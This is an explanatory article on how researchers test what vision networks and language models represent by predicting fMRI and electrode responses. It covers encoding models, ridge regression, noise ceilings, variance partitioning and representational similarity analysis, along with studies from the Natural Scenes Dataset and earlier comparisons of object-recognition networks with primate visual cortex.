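# Using brain-response prediction to test what vision networks and language models represent

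## What does it mean to compare a neural network with a brain?

An artificial neural network and a human brain can take in the same photograph or sentence, and each responds with a pattern of activity that researchers can record as numbers. Comparing the two means measuring how well one set of numbers predicts the other. Typically, a person lies in a brain scanner and views several thousand pictures. The researcher runs the same pictures through a network, uses most of them to fit a mapping, called an encoding model, from the network's internal numbers to the responses of a brain region, and tests the mapping on the rest. If it predicts well, the network carries some information that the brain region also carries. Good prediction alone does not show which information they share or whether they hold it in the same form, and most disputes in this field are about those two questions.

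The method grew out of research on both language and vision. According to *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language* (2019), Mitchell and colleagues showed in 2008 that lists of numbers summarising how a word occurs in written text could predict the brain activity of people shown that word on its own. Other groups then extended the work to sentences and neural language models. In vision, according to *Net2Brain* (Bersch, Vilas and colleagues, 2025), deep networks became better than other models at predicting activity in the visual system over about a decade.

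### Layers, activations and embeddings

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in steps, or layers. The first layer receives the input as numbers, such as the red, green and blue values of each pixel in a photograph. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, for instance one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Each layer's activations are the input to the next layer, until the last layer produces an output such as the label "dog". Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good by some chosen measure, and nobody decides beforehand what an individual unit should respond to.

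One input therefore produces a different list of numbers at every layer. For example, the version of BERT, a 2018 language model, that Toneva and Wehbe (2019) examined in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing* has 12 layers of 768 units, so each word of a text produces 12 lists of 768 numbers. A list that represents a whole word, sentence or image is called an embedding. A well-trained network gives similar embeddings to inputs that resemble each other in some respect. That respect can change from layer to layer, so a comparison with a brain has to specify the layer as well as the network.

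### Three kinds of network

The networks that researchers set beside brains differ in size and design, but the difference that matters most here is what they learned from.

AlexNet is a vision-only network trained on a large collection of labeled photographs to name the object in each one. Other vision-only networks learn without labels, for example by learning to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same picture.

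CLIP is a vision-language model with an image encoder and a text encoder. It was trained on hundreds of millions of photographs paired with their captions. Training adjusted its weights so that each photograph's embedding was close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. After training, the image encoder takes only pixels as input, as AlexNet does, so any influence of language is already in its weights.

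MPNet is a text-only language model. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2025) used a version that turns a sentence into an embedding of 768 numbers, and compared it with the brains of people looking at photographs. The researchers gave MPNet five written captions for each photograph and averaged their embeddings. People had to look at the photographs to write the captions, so human visual systems had already picked out the objects and actions worth mentioning. The developers of this version of MPNet had also trained it further to give consistent embeddings to different descriptions of the same scene, using captions from the collection that supplied the photographs.

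### What a scanner and an electrode measure

When neurons in a patch of brain become more active, the blood supply to that patch changes, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects the resulting change in oxygen. Neurons fire within milliseconds, but the blood response peaks about four to five seconds after the neural event, according to the review *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*. The measurement is also spatially coarse, because the scanner divides the brain into voxels, cubes a millimetre or more on a side, and returns one number for each.

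A single voxel pools the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. *Shared computational principles for mouse superior colliculus and primate population orientation selectivity* gives an example of the detail this can hide. In the first visual area, neurons that respond most to edges of the same tilt sit together in small columns. A voxel 2.5 millimetres wide covers about 25 of these columns, which respond most to a range of tilts, so their differences largely cancel out. A network unit that detects edges of one particular tilt could therefore closely match some individual neurons but only weakly match the voxel's activity.

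Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, describes experiments that recorded blood responses and electrical activity in monkeys at the same time. The blood signal tracked a region's input and internal processing more closely than its spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons send their output onward. In some cases the blood response remained just as strong after the spikes had stopped altogether. Logothetis also warns that the signal cannot easily distinguish between input from the eyes and feedback from other brain regions. The response of a voxel in visual cortex may therefore depend on attention or memory as well as on the picture.

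An electrode, a fine wire placed next to a neuron, directly records the electrical spikes of that cell or of a small population within a few tenths of a millimetre. This avoids the delay in the blood's response but covers very few places. Implanting electrodes takes surgery, so most of these recordings come from animals. Bersch and colleagues note that Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict neural activity, relies mainly on visual data from non-human primates.

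### Visual areas and language areas

Signals from the eyes reach the cortex in V1, an area at the back of the head. Neurons there respond to edges at a particular tilt in a small part of the view. V1 and its neighbors V2 and V3 make up early visual cortex. Further along, in V4, many neurons respond to the curvature of an object's outline. In the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of monkeys, and in the corresponding occipitotemporal cortex of humans, neurons respond to complex shapes over larger parts of the view. This high-level visual cortex contains patches that respond much more to some kinds of things than to others. Almost everyone has a region on the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain, that responds more to faces, and a region near the parahippocampal gyrus that responds more to places. Another patch, the extrastriate body area, responds more to bodies.

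In the textbook account, each area in the sequence builds on the one before it. *Concurrent category-selective neural activity across the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* disputes this for all but the first few stages. Whatever the order of processing turns out to be, comparisons of networks with brains can still use "early" and "high-level" to name areas with different response properties.

Language has its own brain areas, in the frontal and temporal lobes and mostly on the left. Parts of them are also known by the older names Broca's area and Wernicke's area. Researchers locate these areas by having people read sentences and strings of pronounceable nonsense words, then finding the voxels that respond more to the sentences. *The Extended Language Network* (Wolna, Wright and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 772 people, 86 of whom also listened to stories. The core areas respond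 to both written and spoken language, which suggests that they process its content rather than its look or sound. The study also found 17 areas outside this core that respond to both, but the language-selective areas outside the core take up less than 5% of the brain's grey matter.

### The Natural Scenes Dataset

Many comparisons use the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which Allen, St-Yves and colleagues describe in *A massive 7T fMRI dataset to bridge cognitive neuroscience and artificial intelligence*. They screened 14 people and chose the eight with the cleanest signals. Each was meant to view 10,000 colour photographs three times over 40 scanning sessions. Four people finished, and the other four stopped after 30 to 32 sessions, partly because the scanner was due for decommissioning. Each person saw 9,000 to 10,000 images up to three times, and the dataset contains 70,566 different photographs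 in all. Only one person saw most of the photographs. The researchers planned to show 1,000 to everyone, and all eight people saw 515 of these the full three times.

The scanner had a field strength of 7 tesla, compared with the 1.5 or 3 tesla usual in hospitals, which allowed voxels of 1.8 millimetres. Each photograph stayed on the screen for three seconds, with a one-second gap before the next. The blood response takes about that long to peak, so the responses to successive pictures overlap, and Allen and colleagues had to develop statistical methods to separate them.

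The photographs come from Microsoft's Common Objects in Context collection (COCO). People had already labelled the objects in these images, and each image had five captions written by people who were not scanned. The captions make the dataset so useful for language models because they pair each brain response with a description of the image that caused it.

Allen and colleagues could see the course of the visual pathway in the data without using a network. When they arranged the photographs by the similarity of the responses they evoked, pictures of people, animals and inanimate objects formed an orderly progression in high-level visual cortex but not in V1 to V3. They cautioned that photographs of people also share shapes and textures, which could produce the grouping without any representation of "person" as such. The same doubt applies to every network that predicts these responses.

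While viewing the pictures, participants reported whether they had seen each one at any earlier point in the experiment. The task kept them attentive, and they performed above chance even when up to a year had passed between showings. But someone who has to remember thousands of photographs may well do it by putting them into words. Doerig and colleagues concede that they cannot fully rule out such silent captioning, which would give caption embeddings an advantage. The worry is greater for high-level visual cortex than for V1, because Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, describe later visual areas as more sensitive to the person's task, though still driven mainly by the stimulus. *The language network is not engaged in object categorization* provides some evidence against silent captioning. It found that the language areas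 responded no more strongly when people categorised objects than when they read nonsense words. However, categorising objects is a different task from memorising scenes, so the question remains open.

NSD remains in wide use. *BrainJanus* (2026) describes it as the largest public dataset that pairs high-resolution fMRI with natural images, and *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026) uses it with recent vision networks such as DINOv3. A newer dataset, LAION-fMRI, covers five people and 25,052 images. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) developed a model on LAION-fMRI and held out NSD as an independent test. Testing across datasets is valuable because a large literature otherwise rests on data from eight people, one photo collection and one memory task.

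### Two questions for the same data

Suppose a network's activations predict the responses of a region in high-level visual cortex. A neuroscientist may take this as evidence about the brain, treating the network as a candidate model of the region and its training as a clue to what the region might be for. Someone who studies networks can instead use the brain region as a probe of what the network has learned.

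Toneva and Wehbe set out the second reading for language models and presented it as a departure from earlier work. They used recordings of people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter novel one word at a time, ran the same text through a network, and fitted encoding models to predict activity in each part of the brain from each layer. When a layer predicted a region's responses to text left out of the fitting, they concluded that the two shared information. They then used earlier experiments on the region to interpret what that information might be. Some language areas respond to isolated words as well as to sentences, while others respond only to longer passages. A layer that predicts activity in the areas that need longer passages presumably carries information about how words combine.

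They first tried the approach on a case where they knew the answer. A word embedding from ELMo, a language model of the time, should contain information about a word's length and part of speech. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the skull and can track brain activity millisecond by millisecond. The embedding and the number of letters predicted a shared portion of the activity over visual cortex, starting about 100 milliseconds after the word appeared. The embedding and the part of speech did the same at the left front of the head, at around 200 milliseconds. Both timings matched what was already known about reading.

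The last step, inferring a function from a region, is the weak one. A region can take part in several processes, so its activity does not show which of them is under way. Neuroscientists call the mistake of assuming that it does reverse inference. Toneva and Wehbe guarded against it by interpreting only regions with well-studied functions, or cases like the ELMo test, in which a known property of the word accounts for some of the same activity. They also did not rank networks by their scores, because two networks may organise the same information differently. Instead, they varied one thing at a time within a single network.

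The two readings also call for different networks. Allen and colleagues trained one, GNet, from scratch on the brain responses in NSD. That is sensible if the goal is the best available model of visual cortex, but it doesn't help show what a network learns from photographs or text, because the brain data shaped GNet's features. The readings also differ in what a good score leaves out. An encoding model gives weight to the activations that help predict the brain and can give the rest little or no weight, so a network could score well even if most of its units represented things no brain region responds to.

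### Why use a brain as a probe?

The second reading is of practical use to people who study the insides of AI systems, because the units of a trained network come without labels. A researcher can record every activation exactly and still not know what it represents. The brain provides a reference outside the network, though nobody designed it for that purpose. Decades of experiments have produced at least rough descriptions of what many brain regions respond to, such as edges, faces or sentences.

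The more common tool for testing what a network represents is the linear probe. A researcher picks a property, such as whether a photograph contains a dog, labels a set of images for it, and tests whether a weighted sum of a layer's activations predicts the label. The network's own weights stay fixed. Doerig and colleagues used such a readout and found that networks trained to produce caption embeddings also carried information about the object categories in an image. An encoding model uses almost the same mathematics to predict a measured brain response instead of a label.

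Successful predictions are harder to interpret when the target is a brain response instead of a label. When a probe for "dog" succeeds, the researcher knows what it has found, because the researcher chose the label. A voxel's response mixes many properties of a picture with noise, and a successful prediction may depend on any of those properties. Mehta and colleagues argue that deep encoding models in general predict brain activity accurately but make it hard to tell which features of the stimulus the predictions depend on. Labels also cost far less than a year of scanning.

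A probe can only find a property that somebody has thought of and can label. Toneva and Wehbe argue that the more interesting aspects of language, such as high-level meaning, are hard to turn into a labelled test. A brain response to a sentence or a scene may reflect such aspects even if nobody can define them, so predicting it may test for properties that a probe would miss. Both probes and encoding models fit a mapping that is not part of the network, so success shows that a layer contains the information, but later layers may not use it.

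## How is a brain response predicted from a network and scored?

An encoding model usually predicts the response of a voxel or electrode to a photograph as a weighted sum of the network's activations for that photograph, with separate weights for each voxel or electrode. This calculation is simple, and most of the difficulty is in the choices around it. Some of those choices can change a score about as much as switching networks.

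### Two tables of numbers

The procedure starts with two tables, each with one row per photograph. The first contains the brain responses, with one column per voxel. In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Conwell, McMahon and colleagues used 1,000 NSD photographs and the four people who had seen all of them three times, and averaged each person's three responses to each photograph. For monkeys viewing the same photographs, each entry was the firing rate at one electrode, averaged over 150 milliseconds and then over many showings.

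Films and speech have no separate trials, and the blood response lags behind them by several seconds. To account for this, Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, enter copies of each feature delayed by 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. The regression fits a weight for each copy, so the lag can differ between voxels.

The second table contains the network's activations at one layer. A language model produces a list of numbers for every word or piece of a word, so the researcher also has to decide which numbers represent the whole caption. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) used the last piece of the caption for GPT-2, because the model has processed the entire sentence only at that point. They recorded every layer because the final one is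 rarely the best predictor of brain activity. Encoding scores rose when they replaced one randomly chosen human caption per photograph with the average embedding of all five.

A layer of a vision network can have hundreds of thousands of activations, so researchers usually shrink the table before fitting. Bavaresco and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most across photographs, and kept enough of them to preserve 99% of the variance. Conwell and colleagues multiplied the activations by a sparse random matrix, which gave 5,920 new features, each a random mixture of the old ones. That odd number comes from a theorem, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. For m photographs and a tolerance ε, a random projection can preserve the squared distance between every pair of photographs to within a factor of 1 ± ε if it has at least

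4 ln(m) / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

dimensions. With m = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this is 5,920. The same step turns a sentence embedding of 768 numbers into 5,920 numbers, which adds columns to the table but no information.

### Ridge regression

To fit the weights for one voxel, researchers typically use ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights:

β̂ = the β that minimises ‖y − Xβ‖² + α‖β‖²

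Here n is the number of training photographs and d is the number of features. X is the n × d table of activations, y is the list of the voxel's n responses, and β is a list of d weights. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squares of all entries. The number α, zero or larger, sets the strength of the penalty, and β̂ is the solution. The formula has no constant term because the researcher has already subtracted the mean from each column of X and from y.

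The penalty is there because the features often outnumber the photographs. Conwell and colleagues had 500 training photographs and 5,920 features. With more unknown weights than equations, infinitely many sets of weights reproduce the training responses exactly, including their noise, and most of these predict new responses badly. The penalty singles out one solution with small weights. Setting the derivative of the expression to zero gives (XᵀX + αI)β = Xᵀy, and therefore

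β̂ = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns exchanged, I is the d × d identity matrix, and the exponent −1 denotes the matrix inverse. If d is larger than n and α is zero, the inverse does not exist. Any positive α fixes that. The predicted response to a new photograph is then the sum of its activations, each multiplied by its weight.

With a single feature, the ridge weight is Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + α), where xᵢ is the feature's value and yᵢ the response for photograph i. If Σxᵢ² and α are both 100, the penalty halves the weight. If the feature varied ten times as much across the photographs, Σxᵢ² would be 10,000, and the same penalty would reduce the weight by only 1%. With many features, the same holds along each principal direction of the activations. Ridge predictions therefore depend most on the directions in which the activations vary strongly. A property that changes the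 activations only slightly may contribute little to the score, even if the activations contain full information about it.

### Choosing the penalty and the layer

Researchers choose α by cross-validation, because choosing the value that best fits the training responses would always give zero. For each candidate α, they split the training photographs into, say, five parts, fit the weights on four, predict the responses to the fifth, and repeat until they have predicted every part. They then keep the α with the best average prediction. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each part is a single photograph. Conwell and colleagues tried penalties from 0.1 to 10 million and chose one separately for each voxel. Doerig and colleagues used fractional ridge regression, in which the researcher sets the length of the weight vector as a fraction of its unpenalised length. They tried 20 fractions, from 0.05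 to 1.

The final test requires photographs that were not used in any earlier step. Doerig and colleagues set aside the 515 that all eight NSD participants had seen three times. Bavaresco and colleagues had only 906 photographs and also rotated which ones formed the test set, choosing α again within the training portion each time. Such splits assume that test items are independent of training items, an assumption that fails badly when neighbouring moments of one story appear in both the training and test sets.

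The layer should also be chosen without using the test data, but this is not always done. For each voxel, Bavaresco and colleagues report the test correlation of whichever layer predicted that voxel best. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, and deeper networks have more layers to choose from. With 906 photographs, a correlation near 0.35 has a sampling error of about 0.03. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their errors are largely correlated and the inflation is probably smaller than that, but averaging over thousands of voxels does not remove it. The inflation matters most when comparing networks of different depths. The study sampled ResNet-50, a vision network, at a handful of depths and KaLM Embedding, a text-only language model, at more than 40 layers. Choosing the layer by cross-validation on the training photographs, then scoring only that layer on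 the test set, would avoid this bias.

### The score

The usual encoding score is Pearson's correlation, r, between predicted and measured responses to the test photographs. It is 1 if the two have a perfect positive linear relation and 0 if they have no linear relation. Researchers average r over the voxels in a region. Correlation ignores scale, so halving every prediction leaves r unchanged. Some studies instead report the coefficient of determination, R², which penalises errors of scale. The square of r is the share of variance the predictions would explain after the best rescaling, and it can be higher than R² for the same predictions.

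To check that a score exceeds chance, Bavaresco and colleagues shuffled the training responses among the photographs 1,000 times and refitted the model each time. The real model outperformed the shuffled ones at 90% or more of the voxels for every network and caption type. This is a low bar because, with 500 test photographs, a correlation of about 0.09 is significant for a single voxel at the conventional 5% level but explains less than 1% of the variance.

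### The noise ceiling

A voxel's measured response varies somewhat between showings of the same photograph, and a model given only the photograph cannot predict that variation. *Methods for computing the maximum performance* (Lage-Castellanos et al., 2019) describes the noise ceiling as the limit that this measurement noise puts on prediction accuracy.

Allen and colleagues estimated a ceiling for every voxel in NSD. They treated each response as a signal that depends only on the photograph, plus random noise that averages zero. After rescaling a voxel's responses within each session to a variance of 1, they computed the variance across the three showings of each photograph and averaged it over photographs. This estimates the noise variance, σ²(noise). The remainder, 1 − σ²(noise), estimates the signal variance, σ²(signal). They call the ratio σ(signal)/σ(noise) the noise-ceiling signal-to-noise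 ratio, or ncsnr. Averaging over n showings divides the noise variance by n and leaves the signal as it was, so the largest share of variance that any model can explain is

ceiling = σ²(signal) / (σ²(signal) + σ²(noise)/n) = ncsnr² / (ncsnr² + 1/n)

If a voxel's signal and noise are equally strong (ncsnr = 1), averaging its responses over three showings gives a noise ceiling of 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75. An encoding model with r = 0.6 explains 0.36 of the variance in this voxel, which is 0.36/0.75, or 48%, of what any model could explain. Some researchers instead divide the correlation by the highest possible correlation, √0.75 ≈ 0.87, and would report 0.69 for the same result. Normalised scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same convention.

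Most voxels are much noisier than this one. Researchers commonly keep only voxels with an ncsnr above 0.2, as Conwell and colleagues did.

| ncsnr | Ceiling, one showing | Ceiling, three showings | Highest possible r, three showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (common cut-off) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 0.26 (typical NSD voxel) | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

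Allen and colleagues found a median ncsnr of 0.26 in a broad region of visual cortex, averaged over four participants. A perfect model of a voxel with that ncsnr would reach a correlation of only 0.41, so a raw score of 0.35 there would be very good. In a voxel with an ncsnr of 1, the same score would leave most of the signal unexplained.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the ceiling. Bavaresco and colleagues chose not to because it can mix up the quality of the data with the size of the effect. Division also magnifies errors in the noisiest voxels. At a ceiling of 0.11, an error of 0.02 in the variance explained becomes an error of about 0.18. But raw scores are hard to compare across brain areas with different amounts of noise, which is how Bavaresco and colleagues explained the differences in their average scores between face, body and place areas. Comparing two networks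 on the same voxels avoids most of these problems because the ceiling is the same for both.

The ceiling also depends on what counts as noise. If someone recognises a photograph on its second showing and the voxel therefore responds differently, the formula counts the change as noise, although it may reflect a real process in the brain. The ceiling is also the score for a perfect model with perfectly estimated weights, so a network may fall short because it lacks features the voxel responds to or because the researcher had too few photographs to fit the weights well.

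Doerig and colleagues also compared their encoding model's accuracy with the correlation between one person's responses and the average responses of the other seven. This correlation is a useful reference but not an upper limit, because they fitted the model to the individual and it could pick up responses peculiar to that person. At some voxels, the model predicted the person's responses better than the average of the other seven did.

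### Splitting the variance between two sets of features

Two networks with equal scores can predict the same part of a response or different parts. Variance partitioning distinguishes these cases. The researcher fits three encoding models to the same voxel, one with each network's features and one with both sets together, and compares the share of variance each model explains on test photographs.

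Suppose a vision network's features explain 0.30 of the variance in a voxel's response, caption embeddings explain 0.26, and the two together explain 0.34. Adding the vision features to the caption embeddings raises the total from 0.26 to 0.34, so 0.08 is unique to the vision features. Adding the caption embeddings to the vision features raises it from 0.30 to 0.34, so 0.04 is unique to the caption embeddings. The remaining 0.22 (0.30 + 0.26 − 0.34) is shared, so either set can predict it alone.

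The shared part is the largest here, and it cannot be attributed to either set of features. Photographs of beaches tend to have a long horizontal edge and a caption that contains the word "beach". A voxel that responds to horizontal edges will respond to beaches, and so will a voxel that responds to beaches as such. If every beach in the collection has the edge and no other photograph does, both sets of features predict both voxels equally well, and regression cannot distinguish the two voxels, even with more photographs of the same kind.

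The unique parts also need careful interpretation. The 0.04 unique to captions is unique only relative to this vision network. It might reflect something linguistic, or a visual property that the captions mention and the network doesn't represent, in which case a better vision network could account for it too.

Partitioning variance among three sets of features requires seven regressions. Conwell and colleagues partitioned the variance in human high-level visual responses among a vision network, a language model and recordings from monkeys. All three shared 46.6% of the variance they jointly explained.

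The subtraction can also go wrong. A joint model has more weights to estimate from the same photographs, so it can predict new responses worse than one of its parts. If the joint model in the example had explained only 0.29, the share unique to captions would come out at −0.01, which makes no sense as a share of variance. One remedy is banded ridge regression, which gives each set of features its own penalty:

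‖y − X₁β₁ − X₂β₂‖² + α₁‖β₁‖² + α₂‖β₂‖²

If the second set is no help, cross-validation can choose a very large α₂ and all but remove it.

Dupré la Tour and colleagues demonstrate the effect with recordings of people watching silent film clips. One set of features was hand-made labels for the objects and actions in each clip, taken from WordNet, a dictionary that organises words by meaning. The other measured the motion and edges in each part of the screen. On their own, the labels predicted category-selective areas, as expected, but they also predicted early visual cortex and motion-sensitive areas. They predicted early visual and motion-sensitive areas because certain things in films tend to come with certain patterns of motion, and presumably not because those areas represent dictionary categories. When the researchers fitted both sets together with banded ridge regression, the labels helped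 predict only category-selective areas, and the motion features helped predict only early visual and motion-sensitive ones.

That division is partly due to the method. Banded ridge regression tends to drop redundant feature sets, so when two sets overlap, the better predictor can be credited with the variance they share as well as the variance it alone explains. Decades of independent evidence support the result for film clips and early visual cortex. No such evidence exists for most pairs of neural networks, where the better predictor may be only slightly better, and for reasons unrelated to the brain.

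### Comparing similarities instead of fitting weights

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests whether the same pairs of photographs produce similar responses in the brain and in the network. It has four steps and uses no regression.

1. For each pair of photographs, compute how different the two patterns of activity in a brain region are, for instance as 1 minus the correlation between them.
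2. Arrange these differences in a square table, called a representational dissimilarity matrix, with one row and one column per photograph.
3. Build the same table from the network's activations.
4. Take the entries above the diagonal of each table, so that every pair counts once, and correlate the two lists.

Suppose that a brain region's responses to three photographs differ by 0.2 between a dog and a cat, 0.8 between the cat and a street, and 0.9 between the dog and the street. In the network, the corresponding differences are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7. The dog and cat are the most similar pair in both, but the dog is further from the street in the brain region and the cat is further from it in the network. Spearman's correlation, which compares only the rank order of the differences, is 0.5. Bavaresco and colleagues used this measure, while Doerig and colleagues used Pearson's correlation.

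Ten thousand photographs make almost 50 million pairs, so Doerig and colleagues drew 100 photographs at a time, compared the 4,950 pairs among them, and repeated this with new photographs until they had used them all. They then averaged the results. To map the whole brain, they ran the analysis on a small sphere of tissue centred on each voxel in turn.

Doerig and colleagues preferred RSA for comparing networks because it fits no weights to the brain data and so treats every network the same way. In an encoding model, a network with more features gives the regression more predictors, which may account for part of its advantage. RSA also has its own ceiling, which depends on how much people agree. Bavaresco and colleagues estimated this ceiling by correlating each participant's table with the group's average table. Including that participant in the average gives an upper bound, and leaving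 them out gives a lower one.

RSA's lack of fitted weights is also a limitation, because every unit in the network affects the comparison in proportion to how much it varies, even if it is unrelated to the brain region. A network could contain every feature that the region responds to and still get a low RSA score because other features dominate its similarities. An encoding model would give the relevant features more weight. Encoding models are therefore better suited to testing what a network contains, and RSA to testing how its representation is organised overall. The best-scoring layer can differ between the two methods. In Qwen3 Embedding, a text-only language model, Bavaresco and colleagues found the best encoding scores at layers 26 to 29, but the best RSA scores at layer 24 for face and body areas and at layer 31 for place areas.

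### Matching the mapping to the question

RSA and ridge regression differ in flexibility, and nonlinear mappings, such as a small neural network trained to predict brain responses from activations, are more flexible than either. *Beyond linear regression* (Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2022) argues that no mapping is right in general and that researchers should choose one based on what they want to find out.

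If the aim is to simulate experiments on a computer before running them in a scanner, only predictive accuracy matters, so any mapping and any features will do, even raw pixels. A flexible mapping is also acceptable for testing whether a brain region contains any information about some property.

A flexible mapping can mislead when the goal is to compare sets of features, as it is in most studies of networks. Suppose a study tests whether an early or a late layer of a vision network better predicts responses in high-level visual cortex. The network computes the late layer from the early one, so a sufficiently flexible mapping could learn the same computation and make the two layers score alike. In the extreme case, a mapping that starts from pixels could learn everything the network does, and the network's activations would add nothing. The best reason for using linear regression to study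 networks is that it restricts the mapping to weighted sums, so the score depends mostly on the features and less on what the mapping has learned to compute.

Another common defence of linear mappings is that a downstream brain area could read out information with a weighted sum of its inputs, so whatever a linear mapping finds is available to the rest of the brain. Ivanova and colleagues point out that this applies only to decoding, which maps brain activity to features, whereas encoding models map features to brain activity. Even in decoding, a linear mapping can use information that neurons do not. For example, a linear decoder can recover the tilt of an edge from voxels in V1 by using large-scale biases across the visual map, which are distinct from the activity of the columns that compute orientation.

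They propose replacing the choice between linear and nonlinear with a measure of how complex the mapping is. Possible measures include the number of free parameters, the length of the shortest description of the fitted mapping, and the amount of training data it needs to reach a given accuracy. If two networks predict a region equally well, the one that needs the simpler mapping is arguably the closer match. The proposal is sensible, but each measure has a weakness. For instance, counting parameters gives the same result for a mapping that uses five features and one that uses 500, if both started from the same list of features. Ridge regression is also not especially simple by that count, since Conwell and colleagues fit 5,920 weights for each voxel.

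### What a high score supports

A high encoding score by itself supports only the claim that, on the stimuli tested, the network's features linearly contain information that covaries with the measured response. Dupré la Tour and colleagues make the slightly stronger claim that some information in the features is also represented in brain activity. Their results with film clips show why the weaker claim is safer. WordNet labels predicted responses in early visual cortex, even on clips not used to fit the model, but the shared information was about motion and edges, which the labels carried only because of what tends to appear in films.

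The claim also applies only to the stimuli tested. The weights that worked for NSD might fail on a collection where beaches had no visible horizon. "Linearly contain" means only that some weighted sum of the features yields the prediction. As with a linear probe, the network may not use the information.

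## Which features do vision-only networks share with visual cortex?

In 2014, two studies by overlapping teams found that networks trained to name objects predicted responses in monkey IT cortex far better than earlier models did. This suggested that networks and brains share features because both have to recognise objects, an explanation that shaped the field for years. The predictions have held up better than the explanation. Later researchers matched the result with networks that were trained without labels, and found that much of what a network shares with visual cortex is also shared with most other networks.

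### Networks trained to name objects

*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) reports recordings from 168 sites in monkey IT cortex, made while the animals viewed 5,760 computer-generated images. Each image showed an object from one of eight categories, such as chairs or faces, on an unrelated background. The object's size, position and angle varied between images. The researchers then built thousands of small convolutional networks, which apply the same local filters across the whole image. For each network, they measured how well a linear classifier could name the object from the network's output, and how well a weighted sum of that output predicted the response at each IT site.

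Networks that were better at categorising objects also tended to be better at predicting responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex. The correlation was 0.55 among about 2,000 networks with randomly drawn settings, and 0.78 when the researchers searched for settings that gave good categorisation. No single setting, such as filter size, correlated nearly as strongly with IT prediction. The best categorisers predicted IT responses as well as networks selected specifically for predicting them.

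They then built a larger, four-layer network and optimised it on a separate set of objects. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site, almost twice as much as the best earlier model. As a control, they also predicted IT responses from the objects' correct categories alone. These predictions were better than chance but clearly worse than the network's, so the network and IT had more in common than category labels.

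Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, tested whether networks separated categories as well as IT does. To make the comparison fair, they used equal numbers of recording sites and network features, and added noise to the features to match the noise in the recordings. Under these conditions, a network built by Zeiler and Fergus that closely resembles AlexNet matched IT. That network and AlexNet also predicted responses at IT sites about as well as recordings from V4 did, although V4 provides much of IT's input. None of the networks accounted for all the explainable variance.

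The two networks also did well and badly at almost the same IT sites, with a correlation of 0.96 between their scores. The correlation between the scores of V4 and the Zeiler and Fergus network was only 0.48, so the agreement was not just due to some sites being easy to predict from anything. The two networks came from different research groups but had apparently captured and missed the same parts of IT's response. However, they had similar architectures and had both learned from labelled photographs, so either could explain the agreement.

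That ambiguity affects the whole 2014 argument. Networks that categorised objects well also predicted IT responses well, but the comparison did not include a network with the same architecture, trained on the same photographs, that had learned to do something other than name objects.

### Learning without labels

Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, trained such a network, a slightly modified AlexNet, on ImageNet photographs without their labels. ImageNet contains more than a million images in 1,000 categories. The network turned five altered copies of each photograph, cropped, rescaled or recoloured, into embeddings of 128 numbers each. Training moved the five embeddings towards their average and away from those of recently seen images.

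The network trained without labels categorised images much less accurately than a matching network trained with them. When Konkle and Alvarez assigned each image the most common label among its nearest neighbours in the embedding, the label-free network was right 37% of the time, compared with 59% for the label-trained network and 3.5% for an untrained one. If networks resembled the brain because they could categorise, the label-free network should have fit the brain worse than the label-trained one.

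In Konkle and Alvarez's study, training with category labels did not make networks better at predicting fMRI responses. The study used responses to two sets of pictures, one with eight objects at five orientations each and one with 72 inanimate objects. Konkle and Alvarez fitted an encoding model to every voxel, built a table of dissimilarities from the predicted responses, and correlated it with the table built from the measured responses. In 56 of 60 comparisons, the label-free networks scored higher than the label-trained ones or did not differ significantly from them. After correction for the number of tests, the label-trained networks never had a significant advantage. Newer label-free methods have since matched label-trained networks at categorisation, but across networks with accuracies from 26% to 73%, Konkle and Alvarez found that better categorisers did not fit the responses to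 the 72 objects any better.

Labels are therefore unnecessary, but the training task still matters. Konkle and Alvarez describe a study of monkeys by Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in which networks that learned to tell images apart matched label-trained networks at predicting the responses of neurons in V1, V4 and IT. Networks that learned to reconstruct the image, predict the next frame of a video, estimate depth or restore colour did worse. Naming objects and telling images apart both favour features that stay stable when the crop or position changes but still distinguish one thing from another, which the other tasks may not do. Such features are plausibly what the successful networks share with visual cortex, though these comparisons do not test that directly.

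The parity also depends partly on the fitted weights. With plain RSA, which fits no weights, the label-trained network did better in the most anterior region for the rotated objects. The label-free network contained the relevant features, but they had less influence on its overall organisation.

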